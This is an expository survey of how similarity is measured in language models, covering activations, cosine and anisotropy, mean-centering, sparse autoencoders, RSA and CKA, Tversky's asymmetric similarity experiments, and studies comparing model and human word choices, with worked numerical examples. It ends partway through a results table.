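# Similarity in model activations, sparse features and output embeddings

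## What similarity means here and where in a model it is measured

A neural network turns each input into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Researchers usually measure how similar two words, texts or images are inside the network by how close their vectors are. Search engines rank documents this way. Psychologists compare the distances with people's judgments, and researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, use them to guess which parts of a model do the same job. But a model contains many vectors for the same word, there are several formulas for comparing vectors, and researchers can instead ask the model directly which words are alike. These methods often give different scores, so it matters which one a study used.

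### One word on its way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. When a transformer processes "This is a robin", it splits the text into tokens (whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 numbers. At this point, *robin* has the same vector in every sentence.

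The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, or layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer an attention step takes a weighted average of information from the tokens read so far and adds it to the vector. A small network then processes the result and adds its own output. No layer overwrites the vector. Each one reads it and adds to it, and the running sum is the *residual stream*. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, write the route of a single token $w$ as

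$$f(w)=\mathcal{P}\circ\mathcal{T}^{(L)}\circ\cdots\circ\mathcal{T}^{(1)}(W_E^{\top}e_w),$$

where $e_w$ picks the token's row from the embedding matrix $W_E$, each $\mathcal{T}$ is a layer, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the prediction head that scores possible next tokens. (The formula leaves out the other tokens, which come in through attention.)

The *activation*, or hidden state, at a given layer is the state of the residual stream after that layer. It depends on the sentence as well as the word, so *robin* has no single activation to look up. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 nouns in eight models. They put each noun into a question about its meaning and into the instructions for their word tasks, and averaged its activations over 50 ordinary sentences. Where a model split a noun into pieces, they averaged over the pieces. They left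 out layer 0, the looked-up vector before the first block, because it reflects the identity of the written word more than its meaning in context.

After the last layer, the model gives each token $i$ in the vocabulary a score, $l_i = e_i\cdot h$, which is the dot product of the token's output vector $e_i$ and the final vector $h$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model writes its answers one token at a time, and similarity can also be measured from these answers, in which case it is called *behavioral*. For instance, Schiekiera and colleagues had models pick the two words closest to a cue out of 16 candidates.

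| Place in the model | What a researcher can compare there |
|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | Token vectors, the same in every context |
| Residual stream after any layer | Activations of a word or text in context |
| Sparse autoencoder attached to a layer | Which learned features an activation contains |
| End of the last layer, or output of an embedding model | Output embeddings |
| Output matrix | Unembedding vectors, one per token |
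| Generated text | The model's answers |

### Three things called "output embedding"

The phrase "output embedding" causes more confusion than any other in this literature, since people use it for three different objects.

A text's embedding can be the last-layer vector of an ordinary language model. Models of the BERT family, which read a whole text at once, add a special marker token and use its final vector to represent the text. Generative models have no such token. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) points out that they do not produce sentence embeddings as such, and that people approximate them with prompts. A generative model uses its final vector to predict the next token. "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in" can both be completed with *Paris*, so the two texts can end in similar vectors though they are about different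 things.

"Output embedding" can also mean the vector from a model trained to give nearby vectors to texts with related meanings. Search systems use embedding models of this type. A generative model's last layer is not trained for this goal.

*Output embedding* can also mean a vector $e_i$ in the output matrix, which belongs to a token and does not change with the text. Many models use one matrix for both input and output (weight tying), so the input vector for *robin* is also the vector used to score *robin* as a next word. It is clearer to call the vectors in the output matrix *unembedding vectors*, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) does, and to keep *output embedding* for the single vector that a model produces for a text or image.

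### Cosine similarity and the narrow cone

Most studies compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The vectors $a=(3,4)$ and $b=(4,3)$ have dot product $3\cdot4+4\cdot3=24$ and both have length 5, so their cosine is $24/(5\cdot5)=0.96$. Doubling $a$ to $(6,8)$ leaves the cosine the same, because cosine doesn't depend on length. The vector $(-4,3)$ is at a right angle to $a$, so their cosine is 0, and $(-3,-4)$ points in the opposite direction from $a$, so their cosine is −1.

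In most models, the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, a property called *anisotropy*, so even unrelated words have high cosines. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, those cosines would be near 0. Anisotropy occurs at practically every place in the table above. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) found mostly positive cosines between input token vectors in almost every model it covered. For activations, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer of every speech model it tested. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) found anisotropy in most of the text embedding models it examined, and *Measuring Affinity* reports an average cosine of 0.518 between unembedding vectors and their mean. The amount varies widely between models. Among six recent language models,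 *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) found about 60 times as much anisotropy in the token vectors of GPT-OSS-120B as in those of the next most anisotropic model.

The best worked-out explanation of the crowding concerns the token vectors. Each training step raises the score of the token that actually came next and lowers the others. Since a score is the dot product $e_i\cdot h$, this moves the right token's vector towards $h$ and every other token's vector away from it. Biś and colleagues (2021) called this the "common enemy effect" and proposed it as the cause of the crowding. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) showed that this effect alone cannot explain the crowding. The push on token $i$ is proportional to $(\delta_{it}-p_i)\,h$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the right token and 0 for the rest. If the model gave the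 right token a probability of 0.7, that token's vector moves by 0.3 units of $h$ and the others together move by 0.3 units the other way, so the average vector does not change. The average drifts only because Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each token's step by the typical size of that token's past gradients, which makes the steps for rare tokens so large that the pushes no longer cancel.

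Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this by training models with one common divisor for all tokens. In a model with 125 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, the length of the average token vector fell from 2.14 to 0.11, and the correlation between the model's cosines and people's ratings of word similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.57. In a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 210 billion tokens, the correlation rose less, from 0.54 to 0.67, and this result comes from a single run. Still, the intervention had the predicted result, and it links the shared direction to worse agreement with people's ratings.

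Rare word pieces explain the crowding at the two ends of a model better than in the layers between. Godey and colleagues found strong crowding in models that read single characters or bytes, where rare word pieces cannot be the cause, and in some vision transformers. They suspect that attention causes it. When they added the same vector to all inputs of an untrained transformer block, its attention concentrated on fewer tokens, and the shared drift and concentrated attention developed together over the training of a BERT model. Their title calls anisotropy inherent to self-attention, which is too strong. In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) found that the large models of the open Pythia series are isotropic because of how their final normalization layer developed in training. It is also unclear whether the crowding is a fault. Bernas and colleagues, who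 survey the competing explanations, note that concentrating on a few directions may be a form of compression that helps a model generalize.

### Subtracting the mean

The remedy when measuring similarity is to subtract the average of all the vectors under study from each vector before taking cosines. How much this changes the results depends on how far the average is from the origin compared with how widely the vectors spread around it. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured both for the 1,000 most frequent tokens in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after averaging each token's activations over many contexts. At the last layer, the mean vector had length 379, and the tokens were on average 115 away from it.

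Suppose two tokens each lie 115 from the mean, in directions at right angles to the mean and to each other. Their raw cosine is

$$\frac{379^2}{379^2+115^2}=0.92,$$

and after centering it is 0. If the tokens lie on exactly opposite sides of the mean, the raw cosine is still 0.83, though the centered one is −1. At layer 6, where the mean has length 54 and the typical distance is 44, the same two arrangements give raw cosines of 0.60 and 0.20. A raw cosine of 0.60 in the middle of GPT-2 can therefore describe the same relation as 0.92 at its end, and comparing raw values across layers is a bad idea.

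Centering can also change which of two words is closer to a third. Here are four words with invented two-number activations: *robin* (12, 11), *penguin* (11, 12), *hammer* (8, 9) and *saw* (9, 8). The raw cosine of *robin* is 0.9962 with *penguin* and 0.9999 with *saw*, so *saw* is closer. Subtracting the mean, (10, 10), gives (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). The cosine of *robin* is then 0.8 with *penguin* and −0.8 with *saw*, so *penguin* is closer.

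Centering also removes most of the influence of a handful of dimensions whose values are far larger than the rest. Adler and colleagues found such dimensions in every transformer they examined, including 10 of the 768 in GPT-2. The values in these dimensions hardly change from token to token, so they inflate every raw cosine but carry little information about any particular word.

Centering helps less in real data than in the toy example. Schiekiera and colleagues predicted the similarities between activations from several other similarity measures, and the share of variance explained rose from 0.503 without centering to 0.587 with it. This increase is weaker evidence for centering than it looks, because centering also changed the similarities they were predicting. Centered cosines also depend on the set of items. *Robin* and *hammer* are perfect opposites above (cosine −1) only because the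 set held two birds and two tools. Adding a hundred other nouns would shift the mean and change all the cosines.

### Sparse autoencoders

An activation is a mixture. The one for *robin* may carry something about birds, something about color, and something about the end of a short sentence. Many researchers assume that a model encodes such features as directions in the space of activations, and that it packs in more features than the layer has dimensions, so that the directions overlap (superposition). A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover them. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, define it by an encoder and a decoder:

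$$F(x)=\tau\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d\,F(x)+b_d.$$

The encoder takes an activation $x$, subtracts a constant vector $b_d$, multiplies by the matrix $W_e$ and adds another constant vector, $b_e$. The function $\tau$ then sets most of the entries to zero, for example by replacing negative values with zero, which gives the long list $F(x)$. The decoder multiplies each entry of $F(x)$ by its own direction, a column of $W_d$, and sums the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training rewards a close approximation and few non-zero entries in $F(x)$.

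Each learned unit is a *latent*. It has an activation level, which changes with the input, and a direction, which does not. The dictionary of directions is large. For each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) loaded an autoencoder with 24,576 latents for 768 dimensions, 32 for every dimension. (The directions turned out to be unevenly spread as well, so the cone problem does not vanish here.)

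Researchers can use an autoencoder to compare two words by the latents they share. Bolik and colleagues use the Jaccard index, the number of latents active for both words divided by the number active for at least one. If latents 3, 17, 40 and 512 are active for *robin* and 3, 40 and 77 for *penguin*, the words share two of five latents and the index is 0.4. The index ignores activation levels, so a barely active latent counts as much as a strongly active one.

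### Comparing whole tables of similarities

Two networks may have activations of different widths, and even at equal width the seventh number in one has no connection with the seventh number in the other. A cosine between vectors from the two networks is therefore meaningless. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues developed in neuroscience, avoids this problem by comparing tables of similarities, each computed within one system. It can also compare a network with a group of people.

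The four words make six pairs. One list gives each pair's similarity in the model, and a second gives its similarity in the system the model is compared with. In this example, the second list contains made-up human ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Pair | Raw cosine | Centered cosine | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin – penguin | 0.9962 | 0.8 | 6 |
| robin – hammer | 0.9948 | −1.0 | 1 |
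| robin – saw | 0.9999 | −0.8 | 1 |
| penguin – hammer | 0.9999 | −0.8 | 2 |
| penguin – saw | 0.9948 | −1.0 | 0 |
| hammer – saw | 0.9931 | 0.8 | 8 |

RSA is the correlation between two such lists. The centered cosines have a mean of −0.333 and the ratings a mean of 3. Subtract each mean from its column, multiply the two columns row by row, and the products sum to 13.8. The squared deviations sum to 3.893 for the cosines and 52 for the ratings, so

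$$r=\frac{13.8}{\sqrt{3.893\times 52}}=0.97.$$

The same calculation with raw cosines instead of centered ones gives −0.42. Centering alone changes the result from apparent disagreement with people to near-perfect agreement, so it is worth checking for centering before trusting an RSA result.

Studies differ in how they fill and compare the tables. Kriegeskorte and colleagues filled them with correlations and compared them by rank, according to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023). Schiekiera and colleagues fill them with centered cosines and compare them with an ordinary correlation. They sampled 500,000 of the about 12.5 million pairs that their 5,000 nouns make.

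*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA), in its usual linear form, starts with a table for each network of the dot products between its mean-centered activations for every pair of inputs. It multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results, then divides this total by the square root of the product of the two tables' sums of squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if all of one network's activations are rotated or multiplied by the same nonzero number.

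### Similar by what standard

Whether one of these measures is good depends on what it should track, and studies test them against three quite different criteria.

*Human similarity* is similarity as people judge it. People find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and Bolik and colleagues checked whether ranking kinds of bird by their similarity to *bird* inside a model gives the same order as people's judgments. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued that these judgments need not behave like distances, which complicates their use as a criterion.

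*Causal similarity* compares the effects of changing parts of a model. Two latents are causally similar if raising the level of either one changes the probabilities of the same next words in the same way. Correlation cannot establish this. Schiekiera and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results, and propose changing or removing activations to see whether the model's word choices shift as predicted.

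*Functional similarity* holds between systems that give the same outputs or serve the same computation. Two image classifiers that put the same label on each of 10,000 photographs are functionally similar on those photographs, though they may differ on others. Klabunde and colleagues warn that easy inputs can produce high agreement, and that differences tend to appear on unfamiliar ones. They also show that if two networks give different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the difference, but that equal outputs imply nothing about the activations, since different activations can lead to the same label.

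### Items, features and whole networks

"Similarity" also covers comparisons of different kinds of objects. Within one model, a study may compare two items, such as the activations of *robin* and *penguin*, or two features, such as the directions of two latents. It may also compare two whole networks through their tables of similarities. Findings about one kind of comparison do not carry over to the others.

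If a second network has the same centered activations as the first, rotated by 90 degrees, *robin* moves from (2, 1) to (−1, 2). The cosine between any two words within a network is unchanged, so RSA and CKA both give the two networks the maximum score of 1. But the cosine between *robin* in the first network and *robin* in the second is 0. A direction that represents "bird" in the first network would likewise not represent it in the second.

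Whole networks can also score high despite mistakes about particular items. The model with the 0.97 correlation above places *robin* and *penguin* exactly as close together as *hammer* and *saw*, but the people rated one pair 6 and the other 8. With millions of pairs, an RSA score can be high even when the ordering within a small category, such as birds, is wrong throughout.

Cosine similarity compares different things for words and for sparse features. A word's activation is a sum of many contributions, and the cosine between two words compares these sums. The cosine between two latents compares the directions of single contributions and ignores how often and how strongly each latent is active. Two words can be close because they share twenty latents, even if the directions of those latents are unrelated. Two latents can also point in nearly the same direction without ever being active on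 the same word.

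## Human similarity that a distance cannot express: Tversky's country comparisons

Treating similarity as closeness in a space is older than neural networks. Psychologists did it with people's judgments, and Shepard (1987), in *Toward a universal law of generalization for psychological science*, gave the idea its best-known form. He asked how likely someone who has learned a response to one stimulus is to give the same response to another. He placed the stimuli in a *psychological space*, choosing the distances so that this probability depends on distance alone, and found that it falls off roughly exponentially:

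$$g(a,b)=e^{-k\,d(a,b)}.$$

With $k=1$, the probability is 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 3. Shepard explains this decline by the learner's uncertainty. Someone who finds that one berry is edible can assume that similar berries are too, but doesn't know how far the edible region of the space extends. The farther away another berry lies, the fewer of the possible regions include both.

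The law assumes that dissimilarity behaves like a distance, which must satisfy three axioms. Minimality requires every object to be at distance zero from itself and no closer to anything else. Symmetry requires $d(a,b)=d(b,a)$. The triangle inequality, $d(a,c)\le d(a,b)+d(b,c)$, requires the distance between two objects to be no greater than the total distance through a third. Ten years before Shepard's paper, Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) questioned all three axioms, calling minimality "somewhat problematic", symmetry "apparently false" and the triangle inequality "hardly compelling".

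### Twenty-one pairs of countries

Tversky's main evidence against symmetry came from experiments with Israeli college students. He and Itamar Gati made 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other, such as the USA and Mexico, or Belgium and Luxembourg. A group of 69 students judged which country in each pair was more prominent, and largely agreed with the researchers. For each pair, another 69 students chose between "country a is similar to country b" and "country b is similar to country a". In all 21 pairs, most of them put the less prominent country first. For North Korea and China, 66 of the 69 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China".

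Two further groups of 77 students rated the pairs on a 20-point scale. One group judged how similar the USSR is to Poland, for example, and the other how similar Poland is to the USSR. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first (t(20) = 2.92, p < 0.01). Tversky reports the ratings only as a test over all the pairs, and the 66 to 3 split is a count of which phrase students preferred. Neither result shows that students rated North Korea much more similar to China than China to North Korea, though people often retell the experiment that way.

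Tversky and Yoav Cohen also found asymmetry in a task without sentences, which is good evidence that the effect does not come only from the subject and referent of English or Hebrew sentences. They flashed two block letters one after the other to 32 people, who pressed a key to say whether the letters were the same. Each person knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. When the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, people wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time. When the other letter contained the standard, they did so 12.4% of the time. Tversky expected this direction if larger letters are more prominent. He still wrote that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in others.

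Tversky's case against the triangle inequality is weaker. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because the two are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Tversky adapted this example from William James and collected no ratings for it. Ratings could not easily have settled the matter. If people rated the dissimilarities of the three pairs as 1, 1 and 5, the ratings would break the inequality. But a rating scale has no true zero, so we may add 3 to every value, which gives 4, 4 and 8 and satisfies the inequality. Tversky conceded that such examples do not necessarily refute the triangle inequality.

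### The contrast model

Tversky proposed to describe each object by a set of features instead of a point. In his *contrast model*, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

$$s(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A).$$

$A\cap B$ contains the features the two objects share, $A-B$ those only $a$ has, and $B-A$ those only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how much a set of features stands out, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nonnegative weights.

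Say that North Korea and China share three features, that North Korea has one feature of its own and China five, and that every feature counts as 1. Take $\theta=1$, $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$. Then

$$s(\text{North Korea},\text{China})=3-0.8\times1-0.2\times5=1.2,$$
$$s(\text{China},\text{North Korea})=3-0.8\times5-0.2\times1=-1.2.$$

The negative value has no special meaning, because only differences on this scale matter. The asymmetry requires that the countries differ in how many features they have and that $\alpha$ be larger than $\beta$. Tversky argued that $\alpha$ is larger because people focus on the subject of a comparison, so its own features count for more. If the question is how similar the two countries are *to each other*, neither is the subject and the weights should be equal. With both weights at 0.5, the score is 0 in either direction.

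Tversky also defined similarity as a ratio, $f(A\cap B)$ divided by $f(A\cap B)+\alpha f(A-B)+\beta f(B-A)$. With both weights at 1, this is the Jaccard index, which is symmetric because the two weights are equal. In the earlier example, *robin* had four active latents, *penguin* had three, and they shared two. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the similarity of *penguin* to *robin* is 2/3 and that of *robin* to *penguin* is 2/4.

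The formula's accuracy depends on having the right features. Tversky asked 40 people to list the features of 12 vehicles, with 70 seconds for each, and 48 others to rate the similarity of all 66 pairs. Simple counts of shared and distinctive features correlated at 0.72 with the ratings, and weighting each feature by how many people had listed it raised this to 0.87, which is good for features listed so quickly. This result doesn't rule out a spatial model, because Tversky treated these judgments as symmetric.

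Another result is harder to reconcile with distances. Asked which pair of countries was more similar, 67% of one group chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. Asked which pair was more different, 70% of another group also chose the Germanies. A single distance cannot make one pair both closer together and farther apart than the other. The contrast model can account for this if people give shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference. The students knew many shared and distinctive features of the Germanies, so they could choose that pair for either question.

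### What a cosine can reproduce

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the same in either order, so no choice of vectors can make North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

The triangle inequality is more subtle. The angle between two vectors is a proper distance and obeys the inequality. Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Topics in Semantic Representation*, turned this into a lower limit on the third cosine when the other two are known:

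$$\cos(a,c)\ \ge\ \cos(a,b)\cos(b,c)-\sin(a,b)\sin(b,c).$$

If $a$ and $b$ have a cosine of 0.9, and so do $b$ and $c$, then $a$ and $c$ must have at least $0.81-0.19=0.62$.

Many programs use 1 minus the cosine as a distance, but this can violate the triangle inequality. For three vectors in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the neighboring vectors are each $1-0.707=0.293$ apart, which adds up to 0.586, but the outer two are 1 apart. So a cosine "distance" can break the rule in the way Jamaica, Cuba and Russia seem to. The angle between the outer two vectors still cannot exceed the sum of the other two angles, so the outer pair can have a cosine of 0 only if the closer pairs are not very similar. This is possible when both closer pairs have a cosine of 0.707, but not when both have a cosine of 0.9.

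Griffiths and his coauthors looked for the same effect in word association, where people hear a cue and say the first word that comes to mind. *Asteroid* often leads to *belt* and *belt* to *buckle*, but *asteroid* hardly ever leads to *buckle*. They compared this with latent semantic analysis, an older method that derives word vectors from counts of which words appear in which documents. Of 4,470 words, *buckle* had the 41st highest cosine with *asteroid*, ahead of *impact* and *shower*. They had trouble finding more examples because the method usually placed the words in such a chain far apart. The triangle inequality mattered only when the cosines between the first and second words and between the second and third were both above 0.70.

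### The same vectors read as probabilities

Word association is also strongly asymmetric. People often say *beer* in response to *keg*, but rarely the reverse. Griffiths and colleagues found that 86% of 45,063 associated pairs were at least ten times as likely in one direction as in the other.

A conditional probability can express this. Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, took ordinary word vectors and put their dot products through a softmax:

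$$p(b\mid a)=\frac{e^{a\cdot b}}{Z(a)},\qquad Z(a)=\sum_w e^{a\cdot w}.$$

The numerator is the same in both directions but the denominator is not. Suppose *China* has a dot product of 2 with each of *North Korea*, *Japan* and *Russia*, while *North Korea* has 2 with *China* and 0 with the other two. Leaving out each word's product with itself, the probability of *China* given *North Korea* is $7.39/(7.39+1+1)=0.79$. The probability of *North Korea* given *China* is only $1/3$, because *China* has three equally close neighbors. The ratio of the two probabilities is always $Z(b)/Z(a)$, so the direction of the asymmetry depends on a single number per word, which is large for words with many close neighbors. That number is quite like prominence in Tversky's account.

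It works only in part. Across 7,096 pairs, Nematzadeh and colleagues found that the ratios' correlation with people's was between 0.01 and 0.20 for Word2Vec vectors and between 0.32 and 0.48 for GloVe vectors. Both methods learn one fixed vector per word. The triangle problem also remained, because when the first two links in a chain of words were strong, the third was never weak in the vectors, though it often is for people.

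Griffiths and colleagues had more success with a topic model, which describes each word by the topics it occurs in. *Belt* can share one topic with *asteroid* and another with *buckle* without making *asteroid* and *buckle* similar. The model correctly predicted the direction of the asymmetry for 79.8% of the strongly asymmetric pairs. But guessing that people name the more common word more often is right for 79.4%, so word frequency may explain most of the apparent human asymmetry here.

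### Similar, related, or alike in their relations

Another problem with this evidence is that word association mixes similarity with relatedness. A cup and a mug are *similar* because they have the same shape and use, while a cup and coffee are *related* because they turn up together, though they have few properties in common. A keg is likewise related to beer but not similar to it. A model that fits word associations well may therefore be a poor model of similarity. Vectors trained on which words occur together can easily mix the two as well.

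People don't fully separate similarity from association either when asked about similarity. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) looked at word choices on which language models and most people disagreed. People sometimes matched *cat* with *meow* and *dryer* with *lint*, where the models matched *cat* with *rat* and *dryer* with *dishwasher*. These examples are too few to show that people in general lean more towards association than models do.

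Two things can also be similar in how their parts relate. An atom is like the solar system because in both, small bodies go round a large one, though an atom is neither hot nor yellow. People's judgments of this kind of similarity do seem to break the triangle inequality. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) reports that people judged *nurse : patient* to be similar to *mother : baby*, and *mother : baby* to *frog : tadpole*, but not *nurse : patient* to *frog : tadpole*. Word2Vec and GloVe scores did not drop in the same way for the last kind of comparison, although a test with only 12 sets of word pairs could have missed a modest drop.

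The usual way to get a relation from word vectors is to subtract one from the other, so that *nurse* minus *patient* represents the relation between them. Snefjella, Ichien and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Judgments of Relational Similarity*, compared such differences with human ratings of 6,191 combinations of word pairs. The correlation was 0.34 for the best layer of GPT-2, 0.27 for the best layer of BERT and 0.22 for the best layer of RoBERTa. It was 0.46 for BART, a program that learns a separate vector for the relation itself. BART probably benefited from having learned its relations from the same collection of word pairs that supplied the ratings. The language models also date from 2018 and 2019, so I would not read much into the gap today.

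### Goodman's objection

The philosopher Nelson Goodman concluded in 1970 that the word "similar" is nearly meaningless, because any two things share endlessly many properties and differ in endlessly many others. If Mary says that John is similar to Bill, we learn nothing until she adds that both are keen chess players, and once we know that, calling them similar tells us nothing more. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) give this example in *Respects for Similarity*. They took the objection seriously because a good deal of psychology uses similarity to explain how people learn and categorize.

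Medin and colleagues agreed that similarity varies with the respect in which we compare things, but argued that the comparison itself fixes the respects systematically. To compare two things, people first work out which part of one corresponds to which part of the other. For example, a striped shirt matches another striped shirt better than it matches striped trousers. People also carry properties over from one thing to the other. "Surgeons are like butchers" is an insult and "butchers are like surgeons" is a compliment, because the second noun supplies the property. This explains asymmetry without Tversky's weights. Medin and colleagues add that people usually combine many properties at once, and that Goodman's question "in what respect?" doesn't address how they do so.

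Tversky's own experiments on context are some of the best support for this reply. He asked two groups of 35 people which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and changed only one of the three:

| Countries to choose from | Sweden | Hungary | The third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

With Poland in the set, the obvious division was between communist and non-communist countries, which put Austria with Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, the obvious division was geographic, which put Austria with Hungary. This change was predictable, because Tversky had asked other people to sort the countries into pairs, and the choices followed their sorting. The effect was unusually large for Austria. The shares choosing Sweden and Hungary moved by 35 and 24 percentage points, while the average over 20 such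 comparisons was 9.

A fixed table of cosines cannot reproduce this context effect, but centered cosines can, even though they are symmetric, because the mean we subtract depends on which countries are being compared. Suppose we give each country two made-up numbers, 1 or 0 for whether it is non-communist and 1 or 0 for whether it is Nordic. Austria is (1, 0), Sweden and Norway are (1, 1), and Hungary and Poland are (0, 0). If we subtract the mean of Austria, Sweden, Hungary and Poland, Austria's cosine is 0.12 with Sweden and −0.6 with Hungary. If Norway replaces Poland, the two values swap. These hand-picked numbers don't show whether a real model's activations would shift as people's choices do.

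### Language models and networks built on the formula

A language model's similarity ratings don't have to be symmetric even if its cosines are, because it reads the two countries in a particular order. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, to rate the 21 country pairs. They used three wordings and four temperatures (a setting for how random the answers are), for 96 combinations of model, wording and temperature. They looked for combinations in which the model, like people, gave higher ratings with the less prominent country first when it saw the two orders in separate prompts, but showed no reliable difference when it saw both in one prompt.

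Uprety and colleagues count nine such cases, though their table lists eight. The results suggest that the models mostly lacked the human asymmetry, so Uprety and colleagues are too generous in concluding that GPT-4 and one of the Llama 3 models are in line with people on this task. At their 5% significance threshold, about five of the 96 combinations would show the order effect by chance if there were none, and GPT-4 showed it at only one temperature and one wording. The models are several generations old, and the study varied only the order of the countries, not the set to choose from.

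*Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) proposes an asymmetric similarity measure for documents. It keeps Tversky's split into shared and distinctive parts but has no weights. The measure takes three documents at a time, and swapping the reference document with the one the measure conditions on changes the material being compared, so the scores differ.

Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, build the contrast model into a neural network. Training requires quantities that change smoothly, but a feature is either in a set or not, so they learn a vector for each feature. An object has a feature if its dot product with that feature's vector is positive, and the size of the dot product gives the feature's strength. The network can then add up the strengths of shared and distinctive features, and it learns $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ along with the feature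 vectors. A layer of this type uses the resulting similarity to compare its input with learned prototypes, where a standard layer would take dot products.

In an image classifier whose other layers stayed fixed, replacing the last layer in this way raised accuracy on bird species from 36.0% to 44.9%. When Doumbouya and colleagues trained the whole pretrained network, accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 83.7%. They also trained GPT-2 from scratch on a small collection of text, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, fell from 136 to 126 with about a third fewer parameters. But an ordinary GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned did best, with a perplexity of 20.0 against 20.5 for the Tversky version. The new layer can also compute functions that a single standard layer can't, so the gains may come from this extra flexibility rather than from a more human kind of similarity.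 Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the learned similarities with people's ratings in both directions, because accuracy and perplexity don't measure how human the similarities are.

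## Word similarity in people's choices, models' choices and hidden layers

Two people may use the same rating scale differently, so researchers instead ask which of two words is closer to a third. Both people and language models can answer this question. An answer can also be computed from each layer of a model by choosing the word whose activation has the higher cosine similarity with that of the third word. One recent experiment compared the layers and written answers of 32 models with people's choices. Another compared the answers of eight models with the same models' layers, without using human data.

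### Cat: rat or meow?

In *The Three Terms Task* (2023), Borghesani, Armoza and colleagues showed people an anchor word, such as *cat*, above two targets, such as *rat* and *meow*, and asked which target was closer in meaning to the anchor. At least 17 of the 1,322 raters judged each of the 2,555 triplets. The first experiment, *Cat, Rat, Meow*, takes the majority's choice as the right answer. Sixteen triplets ended in a tie, leaving 2,539.

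Most people matched *cat* with *meow*, but in the best-scoring layers of all 17 models without instruction tuning, *cat* was closer to *rat*. This isn't clearly a mistake, because the question leaves open whether similarity or relatedness counts, and Borghesani and colleagues did not distinguish the two. *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3* (Digutsch and Kosinski, 2023) reports an earlier result that fits this pattern, from a classic test of word memory run on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Overlap in meaning, as between *lime* and *lemon*, predicted GPT-3's responses more strongly than it predicted people's.

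For the anchor word in each triplet, a program took the first target from a list of nearby words in an older set of word vectors and found the second less directly. The first target is therefore usually closer to the anchor, and people chose it in 70% of the triplets. A rule that always picks the first target would thus score 0.70 without any knowledge of the words.

Borghesani and colleagues also picked many triplets on which 14 older sets of word vectors disagreed, but their figures for these sets look wrong. One set matched people's choices on 79.8% of the triplets and another on only 12.9%, when guessing would give about 50%, and the two sets built from the most text scored lowest. The program probably chose the more distant word instead of the closer one for several of the sets. If so, many of the "controversial" triplets are easy, even though the vectors seemed to disagree on them.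 People's choices are still valid.

### Best layers that match a typical person

The researchers determined a layer's choice by feeding the model each word separately, recording the activation of the word's last token, subtracting the layer's mean and comparing cosines. They did this for the residual stream and for the separate outputs of attention and the small network in every layer. They got written answers by asking each instruction-tuned model which of the two words was closer in meaning to the anchor and telling it to reply with one word. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests, and a model without it is called a base model. The scores below, selected from *Cat, Rat, Meow*, are the shares of triplets on which a model matched the majority.

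| Model | Best layer, base model | Best layer, tuned model | Answers, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
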